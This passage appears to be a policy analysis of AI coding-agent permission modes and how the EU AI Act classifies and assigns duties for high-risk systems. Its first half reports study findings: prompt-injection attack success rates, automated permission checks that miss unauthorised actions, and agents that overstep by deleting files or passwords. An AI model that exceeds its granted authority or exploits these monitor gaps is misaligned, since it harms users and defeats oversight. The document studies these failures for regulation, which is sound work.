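| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, arranged by consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, deciding on every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

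The studies used different people, tasks and definitions of harm, so their rates are not directly comparable. People may also be more alert when bad requests are common. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among dozens of routine prompts, which is closer to ordinary work than a session in which half the requests are bad. The higher rates therefore probably overstate how well people supervise in everyday work.

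Researchers knew about these problems long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues draw on work, including a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, on *over-reliance*, people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. They also cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when installing apps. Agents raise the same problem, with far more prompts and larger consequences.

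Anthropic's other evidence of inattention is weaker. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. But a careful reviewer would also approve almost everything if nearly every request were harmless, and only a test with known harmful actions can distinguish that reviewer from a careless one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of real requests from the company's staff but rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped.

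When people tire of approval prompts, they often switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt told them too little to judge the action's effect; some reports fall into both groups. The reports cannot show how often each mode goes wrong, because they leave out sessions that went well. They do suggest that too many prompts in a supervised mode can push people into an unsupervised one.

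### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared Manual and Auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data analysis. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions in Manual mode, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. "Serious" meant roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. Manual mode also had a higher rate of unrequested harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

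Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers people doing their own work. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison is fair only if the safety systems flag both modes in the same way. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 Auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe.

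Users also chose their own modes. People with riskier work may have kept approving actions by hand, as Anthropic had advised, which would make Manual mode look worse than it is. Because of standing rules, some "manual" sessions involved little manual review. The figures are therefore more useful for judging how Manual mode works in practice than what careful approval could achieve.

### How often automated checks fail

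Anthropic had published less favourable results when Auto mode was new. The company collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something its user had not authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the organisation. Anthropic said at the time that switching to Auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

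The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so a few different decisions would change it considerably. Some of the cases were also actions that employees had refused to approve. Because people had already caught these, the figure cannot show whether the check is better or worse than a typical user.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code the same 128 software maintenance jobs and recorded which actions each product's check approved. The table compares their results with the developers' own.

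| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Share the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when Auto mode was new | 52 real cases | 17% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | Artificial cases of overstepping | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 actions | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 actions | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 actions | 93% |

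The results differ mainly because the tests used different kinds of wrong action. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous. Most of the unauthorised actions in Yang and colleagues' tests were wrong only because they broke a rule that the check had not been given. In one job, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows it to delete only that user's own files, but the request does not mention this limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

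When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checks missed between 8% and 26% of those actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger AI model as the checker did not reliably help, because it still lacked any rule that the request left out. The agents' behaviour also improved, and none proposed an unauthorised action when they repeated the jobs with the rules included.

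The 54% to 93% range is therefore a poor estimate of how often checks miss obvious danger, but it is relevant to ordinary work, where users leave many limits unstated. A human supervisor has an advantage in such work, because the person who made the request knows whose files they meant. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the mistake in a prompt. The figures for Claude Code are also unstable. Three runs of its check on the same 24 actions missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

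Anthropic's 52 real cases fall between these extremes. In most of the misses it examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

A person or a model sometimes cannot tell whether a command is safe just by reading it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on instructions stored elsewhere in the project. They tested six existing safety systems on tasks in which an innocent-looking command started a harmful tool, and the systems let harm through in 35% to 94% of the tasks. Their own system ran each command in an isolated environment, examined the effects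 and undid those it rejected. It let harm through in 8% of the tasks and blocked only 1% of matching harmless ones. One of the six existing systems was Auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its checker, so the results do not measure the version Anthropic sells.

A vendor can also choose how many missed cases and unnecessary blocks to accept. The fast filter in the original Auto mode missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic added a slower review of the actions it flagged, which cut unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If customers complained about interruptions, a vendor could accept more misses to reduce blocks further, without renaming the mode.

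### One model in different modes

The clearest evidence that modes affect risk comes from tests of Claude Code and Codex that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic. The firm tested whether material an agent read during its work could trick it into harming its user. It ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times and gave every model the same attacks.

| | With the automated check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
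| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |
| Anthropic's models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |

The automated check in Codex cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. A rule that treated Codex as a single product would miss that difference. But a rule that treated all unchecked modes alike would also go wrong, because Anthropic's models without the check resisted the attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. The choice of model and product mattered more than the mode in comparisons between the two companies.

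The tests did not include manual approval, and they used a browser connection without the safeguards that the two companies build into their own browser connections. Auto mode may still be vulnerable despite Anthropic's perfect score. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported in late August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time.

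Some evidence favours agents that stop and ask. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless tasks with no automated permission check and counted the runs in which the agent did more than the user had asked. When asked to tidy a folder, for example, several agents deleted the only copy of some important passwords. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products.

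These products differ in more than how often they ask. The scoring also ignores whether the agent finished its task, so an agent that stops early can score better because it had fewer chances to do damage. Stating in the request what the agent was allowed to do had a comparable effect in Claude Code. On matched tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't state this, and in none when it did.

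### What a mode's name tells a regulator

A regulator can learn from a mode's name who is supposed to approve an action and, if the vendor documents the mode properly, which actions have to wait for approval. This helps in comparing modes within one product, as the Codex results show. But the name does not indicate how often the reviewer stops a harmful action, which depends on things such as how many prompts a person has already seen, what the screen shows and whether the check has access to the user's limits. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely professionals watch an agent also depends on time and fatigue.

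The evidence supports ranking Auto as safer than Bypass. It also suggests that Auto is safer than Manual for obviously dangerous commands, although a regulator who ranked modes by the amount of human involvement would put Manual first. For actions that break an unstated limit, nobody has tested people and automated checks on the same cases.

Nearly all of this evidence also concerns whether someone stops an action, such as deleting a file or sending a message. It does not show whether a recruiter reviewing a finished ranking of job applicants would notice if it were unfair. Laws that rely on a person to review such decisions need separate evidence that this kind of review works.

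A regulator could still give a mode lighter duties based on its test results instead of its name. The tests would have to include harmless actions, because a check that blocks everything would have a miss rate of zero. The results would also have to describe the harmful actions. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a miss rate explain how they decided which actions were unauthorised, which limits the request contained and what the check could see. Without those details, a vendor could truthfully report that Auto mode misses 11% of dangerous commands while a critic truthfully reports that it misses 54% of unauthorised actions.

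## Which unit does the EU AI Act use to classify a system?

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes. Neither a mode's name nor its test results can take a system out of the high-risk category. The task matters mainly for exemptions. For example, a system sold for recruitment can avoid high-risk status if it does only limited work there. A vendor can therefore change an office assistant's classification by packaging and advertising it differently, but a user can't change it by switching the assistant from ask mode to unattended mode.

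The Act contains little about agents, so how it applies to them depends heavily on the authorities' interpretation. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But in its briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

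The Commission does not seem to have adopted final guidelines on classification by late November 2026. It extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to finish by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance guide from the vendor Secure Privacy. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed developments including a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but no final classification guidelines. The Commission could still change details of its interpretation.

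### From definition to high-risk status

Under the Act, only an "AI system" can be high-risk. The Act defines this as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It must also be designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". That phrase comes close to describing modes, but it only helps determine which software the Act covers, not the software's risk level. The office assistant is the same AI system in all three of its modes.

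The next step is to establish what the system is for. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. Article 3(13) separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. Suppose a vendor sells a tool for tidying the layout of CVs, and a recruiter finds a way to make it pick the best ones. If the vendor clearly limited the tool to layout, the recruiter is misusing it, which does not make the vendor's product high-risk. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, whether or not anyone ever uses it.

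Article 6 then sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first applies if a system is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

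The other route, which matters more for office software, is a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count. The hiring entry covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It does not cover software that answers new employees' questions about company policy, because they have already been hired. The Commission can add uses if certain conditions are met, but until it does, a risky use missing from Annex III does not make a system high-risk by this route.

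A listed use can depend on who runs the system and who sees the results, as well as on the task. In the European Commission's examples, software that suggests suitable vacancies to a jobseeker is high-risk when an employment agency runs it. Similar software falls outside the list when jobseekers run it for themselves and nobody else sees the results. The task is much the same, but only the agency controls access to work. A rule that named only the task "match people to vacancies" would treat both cases alike.

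### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status through the *Article 6(3) filter* if the provider shows that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Example that may qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task. | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring applications, or labelling material "useful" or "less useful" |
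| It improves the result of work a person has completed. | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different result |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. | Checking officials' completed decisions on benefits for inconsistencies | Proposing a new decision based on the old ones |
| It prepares for an assessment. | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

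These conditions are about tasks, and a small extra feature can end an exemption. The European Commission would exempt software that uses qualifications a recruiter chose to write a job description. If the software chose the qualifications itself, it would be high-risk because it would help decide who can get the job.

A system that meets one of the filter's conditions can qualify even if some risk remains, since the filter does not involve a general assessment of how dangerous the system is. However, the Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly and in light of whether the system materially influences decisions.

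A system cannot be exempt if it performs *profiling*, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A system can lose the exemption even when the person it profiles is not the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, software that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies might otherwise qualify, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

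Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Before the system goes on sale, they must record their reasons, including why it does not profile anyone. They must also register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. If the exemption is valid, neither the provider nor its customers owe the Act's high-risk duties for that system.

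### What human involvement can change

Human approval cannot remove a system from Annex III. Under the filter, the European Commission lets a provider cite human involvement as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system only improves work a person has finished, but adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough on its own.

The Act's classification depends on how the system's work relates to the person's judgement. A tool that corrects the wording of a recruiter's finished interview notes could run unattended overnight and still qualify for an exemption, because the recruiter has already made the assessment. A tool that proposes a shortlist would be high-risk even if it asked permission before opening every file. Ranking the two by autonomy would instead treat the first as riskier.

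Under the draft guidelines, whether a task counts as preparatory depends on its role in the decision and how close it is to the final human decision. Providing general information, such as the text of the relevant law, can be preparatory even if an official relies on it, but making a recommendation about a particular case or evaluating it cannot, even if the official is free to ignore the result.

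The condition on past decisions comes closest to a test of actual oversight. A system may not replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review", which the Commission says must be meaningful and comprehensive. The system must also explain the discrepancies it finds, not just flag them. But the provider must apply this condition before sale, when it cannot know how carefully its customers' staff will carry out the review.

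A provider could also try to make the mode count through the "conditions of use", which are part of the intended purpose, by selling a version of the assistant that runs only in ask mode and saying so in every document. This would make little difference to the classification, because a tool that ranks applicants would still be evaluating them, and a tool that only changes file formats doesn't need ask mode to qualify for an exemption.

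### Agents made of several parts

If exemptions depended only on individual tasks, a vendor could split a high-risk job into harmless-looking pieces. One agent might extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job advert, and a third rank the candidates. Under its draft, the European Commission would treat these agents as a single system if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person. The draft expressly covers agents that carry out linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

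A procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not shape or feed an output that influences an individual case. A CV-formatting tool might therefore qualify when recruiters read the CVs themselves, but not when it is a built-in step in an automated ranking system.

Paragraph 90 of the draft could be read more strictly. It denies the exemption to a function that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the system must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this could exclude a harmless filing function in recruitment from the exemption just because it belongs to an agent. The omission is probably a drafting error. The paragraph cites paragraph 72, which is about a different subject, but the intended reference is almost certainly paragraph 75, where the condition appears. The Commission could remove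 the doubt by correcting the reference and repeating the condition in the final version.

The Digital Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that show which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine. The code does not affect whether a system is high-risk, and the Omnibus does not create a separate risk class for agents.

### Products sold for almost any purpose

A general-purpose product's stated purpose can be broad enough to include almost everything in Annex III. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers products that a provider presents as suitable for a wide range of uses. If the provider's documents do not consistently limit those uses or exclude the high-risk ones, the intended purpose includes high-risk uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

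The documents that count include contracts, usage policies and advertisements. Terms of service that ban high-risk uses will not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote those uses. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

This approach does not fit easily with the Act's definition of misuse. Under Article 3(13), a reasonably foreseeable use can still fall outside the intended purpose, whereas under paragraph 12 being foreseeable helps to bring a use inside it. The two are compatible if a foreseeable use counts as misuse when the provider has clearly ruled it out, and as part of the intended purpose when the provider has left it open. The draft does not explain it this way, and it gives little guidance on how specific an exclusion must be.

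### The office assistant as three tools or one

The office assistant from earlier reformats CVs, ranks applicants and sends rejection emails. Suppose its vendor sells these functions as three separate tools, each with its own instructions and advertising.

The reformatting tool is probably exempt. The European Commission's draft says that converting the file formats of applications can be a preparatory task, and it exempts a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database. Which condition applies is less clear, because the draft describes the database as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The exemption would end if the tool began to mark some CVs as more promising than others.

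The ranking tool is high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is software that produces lists such as "top 5 candidates" for recruiters, which is high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters can override them. Ranking people by suitability for a job is almost certainly profiling too, which would by itself rule out an exemption. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as a high-risk example. Given the exemptions in the draft, "sorting" here must mean something closer to ranking than to filing.

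The draft exempts tools that acknowledge applications or schedule interviews, because they do not affect who is selected. It gives no example of a tool that sends rejections, but one that emails people whom a recruiter has already rejected looks similar, so it is probably exempt too. A tool that chose whom to reject would be selecting candidates and would be high-risk.

Now suppose the vendor sells all three functions as one general assistant for office work and says nothing about recruitment. Under paragraph 12, the assistant's purpose would probably include ranking applicants, since it can do this and a personnel department is likely to ask for it. The whole assistant would then be high-risk. Reformatting CVs would have its own exemption only if the vendor could show that it was a separable function.

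| Task | Sold as a separate tool | Part of one general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Reformat CVs** | Probably exempt | Probably high-risk |
| **Rank applicants** | High-risk | Probably high-risk |
| **Send rejections** | Probably exempt if a recruiter has chosen the recipients | Probably high-risk |

None of these answers depends on whether the assistant runs in ask, check or unattended mode, but they depend heavily on whether the tasks are packaged as separate tools or as one general assistant. The regulator imagined earlier wanted strict duties for four of the nine combinations of task and mode, namely ranking in every mode and sending rejections unattended. With separate tools, the Act covers the three ranking combinations but misses unattended sending. With one general assistant, it covers all nine combinations, including the five that the regulator wanted to leave alone. The Act therefore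 works like a task rule when the tools are separate and like a product rule when they are combined.

The vendor could avoid this by clearly and consistently excluding the use of the assistant to evaluate applicants in everything it publishes. Because the assistant is general, the vendor would also have to exclude other listed uses the assistant could perform, such as marking exams or scoring people's creditworthiness. A customer who then used it to rank applicants would be acting outside the intended purpose and might take on the provider's duties, depending on the rules for changes after sale.

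### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product-safety law.

One reason was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

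Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on sale, so the vendor could launch the ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years. Frequent updates may end the exemption much sooner, depending on which changes count as significant.

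### Arguments for classifying by purpose

Classification by purpose lets the provider know before sale, while it can still change the design, whether a system is high-risk, and the classification is the same in every EU country. Classification by mode could not do this for an agent that switches modes during a session, because a user could make the agent high-risk with one keystroke, long after the provider should have tested it and written its technical documentation.

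The approach also prevents vendors from avoiding the rules by adding a token approval button. The European Commission describes software that checks job applicants' backgrounds and rates them as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the results, but applicants rated "high risk" may drop out before anyone opens their file. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports the same conclusion, though it is only indirect evidence about hiring.

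Human oversight is one of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which makes it hard to justify lighter treatment for a system because tests show that human review works. If good oversight took a system out of the high-risk category, its provider would no longer have a duty under these rules to maintain that oversight. Test results could still inform how a provider meets the requirement.

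### Objections

The provider classifies its own system based on a description it writes itself, and it has an interest in describing the purpose narrowly. But under the Act, authorities can review the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The broad definition of intended purpose also makes it harder for a provider to describe one purpose in the manual and another in a sales pitch.

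The database is a limited check because it includes exempt systems only if the provider accepts that they have a listed use and then relies on the filter. A provider that decides its product has no listed use does not have to register it on this ground. Authorities would have to find that product some other way, and its description may be the most misleading.

The Digital Omnibus shows that EU lawmakers can write rules that rely less on the provider's description. Its ban on "nudification" apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems built to create sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers systems whose design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not added reasonable safeguards. Customers break the ban only if they use a system to create such images, so their duty depends on the task, while the provider's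 depends on what the product can do.

The same approach would be harder to apply to high-risk systems. Almost any capable assistant can rank CVs, so a capability test would cover even more products than paragraph 12 does. Ranking applicants is also legal, so lawmakers could not expect every provider to block it. But they could treat an assistant's reliable refusal to rank applicants as better evidence of a limited purpose than a sentence in its terms of service.

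The opposite complaint about paragraph 12 is that it covers too much. A vendor might have to meet the high-risk requirements for an assistant that most customers use to tidy spreadsheets, or else fill its documents with exclusions. The best defence of the paragraph is that vendors could otherwise avoid the requirements by describing their products vaguely. A company selling a ranking tool would have to meet them in full, while a competitor selling "an assistant for everything" could do the same work without them. This defence is convincing when the vendor sells to personnel departments, but weaker when nothing in its materials or customer base suggests recruitment. The final guidelines could ask for less detailed exclusions in such cases.

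Classification by purpose also misses harm largely unrelated to a listed use. A coding agent sold only for ordinary software development falls outside Annex III, even if it runs without approval and can delete a live database. One answer is that the list was meant for threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that other rules, including those for the underlying models, can deal with such accidents. That may be reasonable when a company loses business records, but it is less satisfactory for rejection emails. The Commission exempts acknowledgement emails because they cannot affect an applicant's chances, whereas a rejection sent to the wrong person might lead a strong candidate to take another job.

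## Do EU duties follow a change of mode or use after sale?

Duties under the EU AI Act follow a change of use more closely than a change of mode. An employer that starts ranking job applicants with a general assistant can take on the duties the Act normally places on the vendor of a hiring tool. Switching from ask mode to unattended mode usually leaves everyone in the same role under the Act, though it can change what they have to do. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and for hiring software they start on 2 December 2027.

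### When a change requires a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the intended purpose the provider assessed.

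Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change that definition. In Article 43, the Omnibus replaced only paragraph 3, according to the text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026).

A new mode or default rarely alters what a system is for, so whether EU duties follow usually depends on whether the change affects compliance and whether the provider planned for it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists changes that may affect compliance, including added tools, altered safeguards and new arrangements for human oversight, all of which can come with a new mode. The paper is not official guidance. The think tank CERRE produced it as part of a series that received support or input from companies including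 Apple and Microsoft.

Vendors can avoid some repeat assessments by planning ahead. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale, if the vendor determined the changes in advance and documented them. The definition in Article 3(23) leaves out any change the vendor foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. But a sentence reserving the right to "add more autonomous modes" would probably not be enough. Schnurr argues that planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and a vendor can hardly assess a mode it has not designed.

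A new assessment may also be less work than it sounds. Schnurr cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, which does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a change does not affect. The vendor of a hiring tool would do its own assessment, because outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III.

### Oversight that matches the level of autonomy

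Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to a rule about modes. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers can build these measures into the product or specify them for the customer to carry out. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, reject its output and stop it.

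Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so a vendor could lawfully offer unattended ranking if it provided other suitable oversight. Ask mode would not be enough on its own. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret and override the output, and approving file operations does not involve checking the ranking.

The customer, or deployer, has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. If following the instructions might endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

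The Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. Neither article mentions modes by name, so much depends on the provider's instructions. If the provider writes only that "a person should supervise the assistant", the employer has little guidance on how supervision should differ between ask mode and unattended mode.

### A user selects a mode that shipped with the assistant

Suppose the vendor sells the office assistant for recruitment, which makes it high-risk, and a recruiter switches to unattended mode before ranking applicants. If the vendor's assessment covered unattended ranking, the switch is not a substantial modification. The vendor is still the provider and the employer is still the deployer. The recruiter does not become a deployer, because they use the assistant under the employer's authority.

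The employer's duties depend on the vendor's instructions. If they allow unattended ranking on condition that a trained person reviews the list, the employer must arrange the review. If they allow ranking only in ask mode, the employer breaches Article 26 by switching modes. The vendor may be at fault too, since oversight under Article 14 must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse. A vendor can easily foresee that users will select a mode from its own menu. Blocking unattended ranking would be safer for the vendor than warning against it.

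The Act is less clear about a setting that the vendor supplied but did not assess. Schnurr describes a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings screen to change how a hiring tool weighs candidates and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. These changes may alter the tool's risks even though its code and training data stay the same. He leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. If it is, Article 25(1)(b) makes the employer the provider of the modified system, although the employer only used a control that came with the product. It would be fairer to expect vendors to assess every setting they ship, but the definition of substantial modification depends on which changes the vendor foresaw in its assessment, and those may not include every setting.

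### The vendor makes that mode the default

Suppose the vendor makes unattended mode the default for new sessions without changing the assistant's abilities or purpose. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends on how the original one treated the old default. If the vendor relied on ask mode as a built-in oversight measure, the new default removes that measure for every customer who doesn't change the settings. This affects compliance with Article 14 and is probably a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned for it in the original assessment. If the vendor had assessed every mode as a possible default and specified oversight for each, it probably needs no new assessment.

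Either way, the vendor must keep its technical documentation up to date and its instructions correct. Employers remain deployers, but they must check that their own arrangements still work. A recruiter who relied on the assistant to pause before sending emails may not notice that it no longer does.

It is also unclear whether a change that *improves* compliance can be a substantial modification. A vendor that made check mode the default might argue, as Anthropic did for Claude Code, that the automated check catches more than people do. Article 3(23) requires only that the change affect compliance, not that it make compliance worse. The Blue Guide, as Schnurr summarises it, suggests that an improvement would not count, because its test is whether the change creates new hazards or raises the level of risk.

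Small updates pose a further problem, because each may be too minor to count as a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodically reviewing whether a series of updates adds up to one, though he warns that reviews would add to vendors' costs. Such reviews would suit a mode like Claude Code's Auto, which kept its name as its rules changed.

### The vendor adds a new unattended mode

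If the assistant originally had only ask and check modes, adding an unattended mode is much more likely to be a substantial modification. Oversight must match autonomy, and the vendor designed its original measures for an assistant whose actions were always reviewed by a person or an automated check. Schnurr gives a similar example of new functions that let a system use outside tools and operate more autonomously. Unless the vendor had already assessed the new mode, it would probably have to complete another assessment before supplying the updated assistant. Its customers would then need new instructions and might have to reorganise their oversight.

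A new mode could also end the exemption for hiring systems that were on sale before the high-risk rules applied. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains in the recitals to the final Omnibus that the provider must comply in full if the system's design changes significantly after that point. If a new unattended mode counts as such a change, the vendor would have to bring the whole assistant into compliance, even for customers who use only ask mode.

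If the assistant is not high-risk, a new mode triggers none of this, however much autonomy it allows. But a more autonomous assistant may take on high-risk work without anyone choosing it. A manager might ask the assistant to "get this vacancy filled", and it might rank the applicants without being told to. Article 25(1)(c) transfers provider duties to someone who modifies a system's purpose, and here neither the vendor nor the employer has clearly done that. Schnurr considers the provision poorly suited to such cases. A regulator would have some reason to hold the employer responsible, because the manager asked for help with hiring, but would have less reason if the request had been vaguer.

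### An employer starts ranking applicants with a general assistant

When an employer starts using a general assistant to rank applicants, who has the provider's duties depends on how the vendor has described the assistant. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything, its purpose already includes ranking applicants. The vendor then has the provider's duties, and the employer has only the deployer's.

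If the vendor has clearly and consistently ruled out high-risk uses, Article 25(1)(c) can make the employer the provider. The employer would then need a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database. It would also keep its duties as a deployer. The vendor would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

Vendors normally have to help a customer in this position. The Digital Omnibus spelled out that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But a vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. The employer may then have to document a system it did not build, with no right to the vendor's help under this provision. This could discourage employers from ignoring the limits a vendor sets, but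 it also gives vendors a reason to exclude high-risk uses that they know their customers want.

Employers may also be able to get help under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Schnurr points out that this provision has no exemption for vendors that prohibited high-risk use, and it is unclear whether such a vendor could still owe help as a supplier.

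The Act also leaves unclear when a customer "modifies" an intended purpose. Schnurr considers it clear that a company does so if it builds a tool on a general assistant to filter CVs and rank applicants. He is less sure about personnel staff who use a company-wide assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills but still rank the candidates themselves. A low threshold for modification would make many ordinary customers providers under the Act.

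The definition of intended purpose makes this harder because it refers to the use described in the provider's documents, which a recruiter's request does not change. On a strict reading, customers could never modify a purpose just by using a product differently, yet Article 25(1) names deployers among those who can become providers. A reasonable threshold would be that the employer has decided to rank applicants this way or tolerates it as a regular practice. A single recruiter's experiment would not be enough, but the Act does not draw this line.

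The choice of mode does not affect who becomes the provider, but an employer that becomes one must design oversight to suit the modes its recruiters use.

Different authorities may also oversee the vendor's changes and the employer's. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise outside companies that use those systems. If the vendor built the assistant on its own model, the AI Office would examine the vendor's new default, and a national authority would examine how an employer used the assistant.

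### Monitoring and behavioural drift

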